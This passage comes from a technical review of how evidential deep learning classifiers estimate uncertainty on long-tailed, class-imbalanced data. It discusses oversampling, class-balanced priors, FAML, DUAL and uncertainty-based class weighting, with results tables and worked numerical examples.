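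The proportion of each kind of input also matters. Suppose that 10,000 images include 9,400 from head and medium classes, 300 from tail classes and 300 from no known class, and that a threshold on u flags 20%, 60% and 80% of these groups respectively. It flags 2,300 images in total, of which 1,880 are from head and medium classes, 180 are from tail classes and 240 are from no known class. Tail-class images are three times as likely to be flagged as head and medium ones, but they make up only about 8% of the flagged images.

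Giving the network separate outputs for unfamiliar images can reduce the confusion. Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *EAT*, add several "abstention" classes and train them on outlier images. They also paste tail-class images onto outlier backgrounds, so that the network learns to recognise the object instead of relying on its surroundings. The network can then assign an unfamiliar image to an abstention class, whereas u alone would show only that the image had little evidence. They consider telling unfamiliar images from tail-class ones the main difficulty, because a classifier's accuracy on known classes is not strongly correlated with its ability to detect unfamiliar images.

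Wang and colleagues' results support that view. On CIFAR-10-LT, none of three standard long-tailed training methods raised the AUC for detecting unfamiliar images when added to outlier exposure, although one slightly improved accuracy. Their own method pulls images of the same tail class together in feature space, pushes them away from outliers and other tail classes, and uses separate final layers for classification. Compared with outlier exposure alone, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT from 73.3% to 77.1%, but raised the AUC only from 89.9% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-100-LT, the AUC rose from 72.6% to 73.3%.

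## Training methods that rebalance evidence or weight classes by uncertainty

Some training methods for long-tailed data treat low evidence for rare classes as a bias and try to remove it, while others use high uncertainty to choose which classes or images to train harder on. Both approaches can raise accuracy on rare classes, but they also change the uncertainty scores, so a score that tracked test error before may no longer do so.

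### Removing the difference in evidence

One simple remedy is to show the network images from rare classes more often. Xia, Han and colleagues combined this oversampling with calibration after training in *Hybrid-EDL* (2022). They report better predictions, confidence estimates and detection of unfamiliar inputs on synthetic and healthcare data with classes of unequal size.

Oversampling does not necessarily lower the uncertainty of rare classes. In the 99-to-1 calculation, drawing both classes equally often raises the rare class's share of the shared region from 1% to 50%, and the best u rises from 0.08 to 0.89. A 50% share suits a balanced test set, but it is far too high if the class is still rare where the classifier is used.

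*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared resampling methods on five datasets with imbalance ratios from 1.9 to 70. Calibration got steadily worse as oversampling became more aggressive. A standard formula for correcting probabilities after undersampling did not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE's synthetic examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. The result supports calibrating after oversampling, as Hybrid-EDL does, although the models were ensembles of decision trees and the effect on neural networks may differ.

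In *Uncertainty-aware Health Diagnostics via Class-balanced Evidential Deep Learning* (2024), Xia, Dang and colleagues changed the loss instead. They first trained an evidential classifier on balanced and imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. With balanced data, wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than right ones in every class, but with imbalanced data, wrong predictions from some minority classes had very low uncertainty. The 99-to-1 calculation leads to the same pattern.

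Their first change, the pooling loss, averages the loss within each class and then across the K classes:

L = (1/K) Σ_c (1/N_c) Σ_{i in c} Lᵢ

N_c is the number of training examples in class c. The pooling loss gives the largest and smallest classes in the heartbeat data equal weight, whereas an ordinary average would give the largest 117 times the weight of the smallest.

The second change gives each class c a learnable prior parameter β_c, instead of using a uniform prior in which every class starts with a Dirichlet parameter of 1. An extra loss term pulls these parameters towards N/N_c, the inverse of each class's share of the N training examples. Xia (2024), in *Reliable and decentralised deep learning for physiological data*, compares this to lowering the decision threshold for rare classes in a softmax classifier.

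The prior can have a large effect. The five heartbeat classes make up 58.4%, 35.3%, 3.9%, 2.0% and 0.5% of the data, so the target parameters are about 1.7, 2.8, 26, 50 and 200. If the network used these values directly, a heartbeat with no evidence for any class would get a 71% probability of belonging to the rarest class and a K/S of only 0.02.

The argument that Shen and colleagues used for a uniform prior also shows what this loss aims for:

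αₖ = βₖ + q(k | x)/λ

Here q(k | x) is the probability of class k when all classes have equal weight, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. As with the uniform prior, the ideal total evidence is 1/λ for every input, so it cannot vary with class rarity or error.

Xia and colleagues use what they call differential entropy as their score, rather than K/S, but their formula gives the average entropy of the class probabilities under the Dirichlet. With two classes and a uniform prior, that average is 0.50 for an input with no evidence and 0.67 for one with 9 units of evidence for each class, so the unfamiliar input would look less uncertain. The formula may be a mistake, because differential entropy normally means the entropy of the Dirichlet density, which is higher for the input with no evidence.

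They tested the method on lung sounds in four classes, skin-lesion images in seven and heartbeats in five. The results, in percent, are averages over five runs:

| Data | Method | Mean class accuracy | ECE | Failure-prediction AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung sounds | plain evidential | 26.8 | 30.4 | 60.3 |
| | with oversampling | 43.4 | 29.7 | 62.0 |
| | class-balanced | 42.2 | 16.3 | 64.0 |
| Skin lesions | plain evidential | 60.1 | 21.4 | 74.7 |
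| | with oversampling | 73.5 | 10.5 | 83.0 |
| | class-balanced | 76.3 | 9.5 | 85.4 |
| Heartbeats | plain evidential | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.3 |
| | with oversampling | 69.0 | 6.2 | 84.8 |
| | class-balanced | 77.8 | 6.2 | 91.1 |

The class-balanced method had the highest AUC on all three datasets. On heartbeats, removing the pooling loss cut mean class accuracy from 77.8% to 41.7% and the AUC from 91.1% to 86.3%. Restoring the uniform prior cut them to 69.4% and 87.6%. The pooling loss therefore accounts for most of the accuracy gain, and the two changes matter about equally for the AUC.

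The heartbeat results are less certain than they look. The test set has 500 heartbeats, so only two or three belong to the rarest class if the proportions match the full data. Classifying one of these correctly rather than incorrectly would raise mean class accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. The AUC depends mainly on the two largest classes. Xia and colleagues describe their uncertainty estimates as fair to all classes, but they do not report the new method's uncertainty or AUC for each class.

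The paper also tests the effect of shrinking one class, using only normal heartbeats and the most common abnormal type. When the abnormal type was cut from 35.3% to 17.7% of the original data, the AUC fell from 87.8% to 67.9% for the plain evidential classifier and from 89.1% to 75.6% for the class-balanced one. Rebalancing therefore reduced the drop in AUC but did not prevent it. At 8.8%, the reported AUCs are 58.7% for the plain classifier and 69.0% for the balanced one. However, all three of the plain classifier's AUCs at that size are identical to those of a softmax network on lung sounds elsewhere in the paper, so they may be a copying error.

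Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim for equal evidence across classes in *Fairness-Aware Multi-view Evidential Learning with Adaptive Prior*. Their method, FAML, classifies objects from several views, such as different sets of features from the same photograph. On breast-cancer data, they found that the network often assigned evidence for Her2 samples to the Normal class in one view and to the Basal class in the other. Even the Her2 samples it classified correctly usually had too little evidence.

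To correct these two faults, training should reduce the total evidence for misclassified rare samples and increase it for correctly classified ones. A class average cannot show whether either correction has happened.

FAML's prior depends on how well the network classifies the training examples of each class:

βₖ = γ × Nₖ / (number of class-k training examples classified correctly)

With γ = 1, a class with 100% training accuracy has a prior of 1 and a class with 50% has a prior of 2. The prior therefore depends on how difficult the class is, and class size affects it only through training accuracy. As training accuracy approaches 100% for every class, the priors become equal again.

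A second term penalises differences between classes in average evidence:

F = (1/K) Σₖ (ēₖ − ē)²

ēₖ is the average evidence for class k, and ē is the mean of these averages. F is zero when the averages are equal, even if the classes have different error rates. FAML also divides each example's loss by the size of its class, following Hybrid-EDL, and encourages the views to agree.

Chen and colleagues tested FAML on five datasets with long-tailed training sets and balanced test sets. FAML had the highest tail accuracy of the seven evidential methods on all five. The table compares FAML with TMC, the earlier multi-view method that merges belief masses by Dempster's rule, on two of these datasets. All values are in percent.

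| Data | Method | Accuracy: head | Medium | Tail | ECE: head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | TMC | 99.2 | 89.0 | 69.3 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| | FAML | 98.3 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 19.7 |
| Animals | TMC | 89.6 | 64.8 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 22.3 | 20.1 |
| | FAML | 91.6 | 80.7 | 58.4 | 14.1 | 18.2 | 17.6 |

A plot of average evidence for each digit class shows that TMC collected much more evidence for frequent classes than for rare ones, while FAML's averages were closer together. A plot of uncertainty on the animal data shows that TMC's was low for head classes and much higher for medium and tail classes, while FAML's was lower and more uniform.

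### Training harder where uncertainty is high

*Disentangling Hardness from Noise* uses high uncertainty to decide which training images matter most. Its method, DUAL, multiplies the classification loss for each image by

w = (2u)^σ

with σ = 3. An image with u = 0.5 has a weight of 1. The weight is 5.8 at u = 0.9 and 0.06 at u = 0.2.

DUAL also tries to avoid overtraining on noisy images, such as aerial photographs with cloud. It softens the label of each image by moving a share ε̃ of the target probability from the true class to an even spread over all classes:

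ε̃ = 0.2 × sigmoid(AU), AU = Σₖ p̂ₖ [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

AU measures aleatoric uncertainty here and is the same average entropy used in the class-balanced method. It is never negative, so the sigmoid lies between 0.5 and 1 and ε̃ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, which means even a perfectly clear image gets a softened label.

The formulas separate rarity from noise only partly, as three ten-class examples show:

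| Evidence | u | Loss weight | AU | Label smoothing ε̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for one class | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 20 for each of two classes | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| none | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.93 | 0.17 |

DUAL gives an image both the highest weight and the strongest smoothing when the network outputs no evidence for it. It therefore treats the image as noisy even if the evidence is missing only because the network was trained on too few similar images.

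A rare image that the network confidently mistakes for a frequent class has the opposite problem, because its classification loss has a weight of only 0.004 at u = 0.08, the value from the 99-to-1 calculation. The KL penalty keeps its usual weight and still reduces the evidence for the wrong class, but the label provides almost no training signal until u rises.

DUAL nevertheless did well on three sets of aerial and satellite images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with TGN, a method that generates extra training images from text, for comparison:

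| Data | TGN: head | Tail | All | DUAL: head | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA | 95.56 | 81.49 | 96.10 | 97.13 | 89.18 | 96.66 |
| DIOR | 91.81 | 84.46 | 90.68 | 90.54 | 87.47 | 91.07 |
| FGSC-23 | 72.24 | 68.93 | 71.76 | 78.21 | 82.72 | 79.98 |

On FGSC-23, a set of ship images, the evidential network alone had a mean class accuracy of 68.2%. Reweighting by u raised it to 75.3%, and label smoothing then raised it to 81.4%. Overall accuracy rose from 72.3% to 76.6% and then to 80.0%. The value of σ seems to matter little, because overall accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 80.0% for every whole-number σ from 1 to 5. With 825 test images, that range is about the size of the sampling error.

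These gains do not prove that u indicates too little data, because DUAL's weights could be helping simply by emphasising images that the network has not yet learned. *Disentangling Hardness from Noise* announces a comparison between epistemic uncertainty and the class distribution, but reports only a rank correlation of 0.99 between K/S and an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty. Both measures are computed from the same Dirichlet parameters, so their agreement is not evidence that either one tracks class size.

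Baltaci and colleagues weight whole classes instead of single images. They train a new classifier with each class's average ensemble entropy, Uₖ, in one of three roles:

- Sampling rate: Uₖ / ΣUⱼ, so a class with 2% of the total uncertainty supplies 2% of the training draws.
- Loss weight: K × Uₖ / ΣUⱼ, which gives that class a weight of 2 when there are 100 classes.
- Margin: 0.5 × Uₖ / max(Uⱼ), which LDAM subtracts from the true class's logit during training, so that the network has to favour an uncertain class more strongly to reach the same loss.

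The table compares test errors (%) on CIFAR-100-LT when each training method used class size and when it used class uncertainty. With no correction, the error was 57.14% at an imbalance ratio of 50 and 61.48% at a ratio of 100.

| Method | Size, ratio 50 | Uncertainty, ratio 50 | Size, ratio 100 | Uncertainty, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling throughout | 61.13 | 66.12 | 66.34 | 72.53 |
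| Gradual resampling | 56.87 | 55.48 | 60.40 | 59.28 |
| Resampling in a second stage | 54.39 | 51.82 | 58.83 | 56.34 |
| Weighted focal loss | 57.60 | 53.85 | 61.41 | 58.33 |
| LDAM with reweighting | 54.27 | 50.40 | 57.98 | 54.55 |
| DRO-LT, feature margins | 46.75 | 46.54 | 51.85 | 51.65 |

Corrections based on class uncertainty gave lower errors than those based on class size, except when uncertainty determined the sampling rate throughout training. At an imbalance ratio of 50, that sampling method gave an error 9 percentage points higher than no correction.

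Repetition probably explains the failure. At ratio 50, the training set has about 12,600 images, and the smallest class has 10. If the number of images per epoch stays the same, sampling all classes equally shows each image of the smallest class about 13 times per epoch and each image of the largest class about once every four epochs. Uncertainty-based sampling gives the most uncertain classes more than an equal share. The network can then memorise a few rare images while training too little on the frequent classes.

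Two other results fit this explanation. Resampling by uncertainty worked well when the network first trained for 160 epochs without it. It also reduced the error from 31.14% to 29.35% when Baltaci and colleagues used a pretrained transformer, which already had useful features. Equal sampling did slightly better in that test, with an error of 28.88%.

The gains were smaller on SVCI-20, where all classes have the same size and only uncertainty can distinguish them. Gradual resampling by uncertainty reduced error by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Uncertainty-based margins reduced it by about one point at two of the three dataset sizes and raised it by 0.3 points at the third.

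Baltaci and colleagues also replaced total uncertainty with its epistemic part in twelve comparisons. This lowered error in eight of them, always by less than one point. If a shortage of data were the main reason these weights work, isolating the epistemic part should have helped more consistently.

### Equal uncertainty or accurate uncertainty

Making average uncertainty equal across classes is harmless if the classes also have equal error rates. Otherwise, it can make uncertainty a worse predictor of errors, as the following example shows.

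Suppose a head class and a tail class have 100 test images each, with 10 errors in the head class and 40 in the tail class. In both classes, the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and wrong predictions average one standard deviation higher than right ones. The AUC within each class is then 76%. If right and wrong predictions also each average one standard deviation higher in the tail class than in the head class, the AUC over all 200 images is 82%.

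Now suppose a training method gives the two classes the same average score without changing any predictions or the order of scores within a class. Because the tail class has more errors, correct predictions in the tail class must now score 0.3 standard deviations lower than those in the head class. The AUC within each class stays at 76%, but the overall AUC falls to 73%.

On handwritten digits, one of the two datasets it plots, FAML's error ranges only from 1.7% to 7.5% across the three regions, so similar amounts of evidence are mostly reasonable. On animals, its error is about five times as high for tail classes (41.6%) as for head classes (8.4%), but its uncertainty is more uniform than TMC's and shows less of that gap. TMC's uncertainty rises across the regions, which at least puts them in the right order by error.

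FAML's calibration on the animal data suggests the same thing. Its overall ECE is 10.5%, but the three regional values average 16.6%. With the same confidence bins, the overall value can be lower than that average only if overconfidence in some regions cancels underconfidence in others. Some cancellation happens by chance because the regional samples are smaller, and TMC's values show cancellation too. But if every prediction had a confidence of 76.2%, FAML's overall accuracy, the ECE would be zero overall, 15.4% for head classes and 17.8% for tail classes, close to FAML's reported 14.1% and 17.6% for those two regions. The medium region does not fit this pattern, since uniform confidence would give an ECE of 4.5% and the reported value is 18.2%.

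The four methods with detailed results differ in what their papers measure after rebalancing:

| Method | Accuracy | Uncertainty by class | ECE | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced evidential | mean over classes | no | overall | overall |
| FAML | by region | plotted | by region | no |
| DUAL | head and tail | no | no | no |
| Class uncertainty | overall | no | no | no |

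None of these papers compares each class's average uncertainty with its test error after the new training method has changed both. Baltaci and colleagues found their correlation of 0.92 in a plain classifier, before they used the averages to train a new one. DUAL's weights push the network to produce more evidence for uncertain training images, which may also reduce differences in uncertainty. The DUAL paper does not test whether the remaining differences still predict errors.

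The heartbeat experiments of Xia and colleagues come closest to measuring the conflict. Oversampling raised a softmax network's mean class accuracy from 38.9% to 71.7% and lowered its ECE from 17.9% to 7.1%, but its failure-prediction AUC fell from 85.0% to 59.7%. Some of that fall could be because the network made different errors after oversampling. Without oversampling, it must have missed most heartbeats in several classes, and those errors may have been easy to detect.

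Evidential outputs did not reliably prevent the drop in AUC. The evidential classifier kept an AUC of 84.8% with oversampling, but only 62.2% with a class-weighted loss. On skin lesions, by contrast, oversampling raised the softmax network's mean class accuracy from 61.0% to 72.7% and its AUC from 74.0% to 80.1%.
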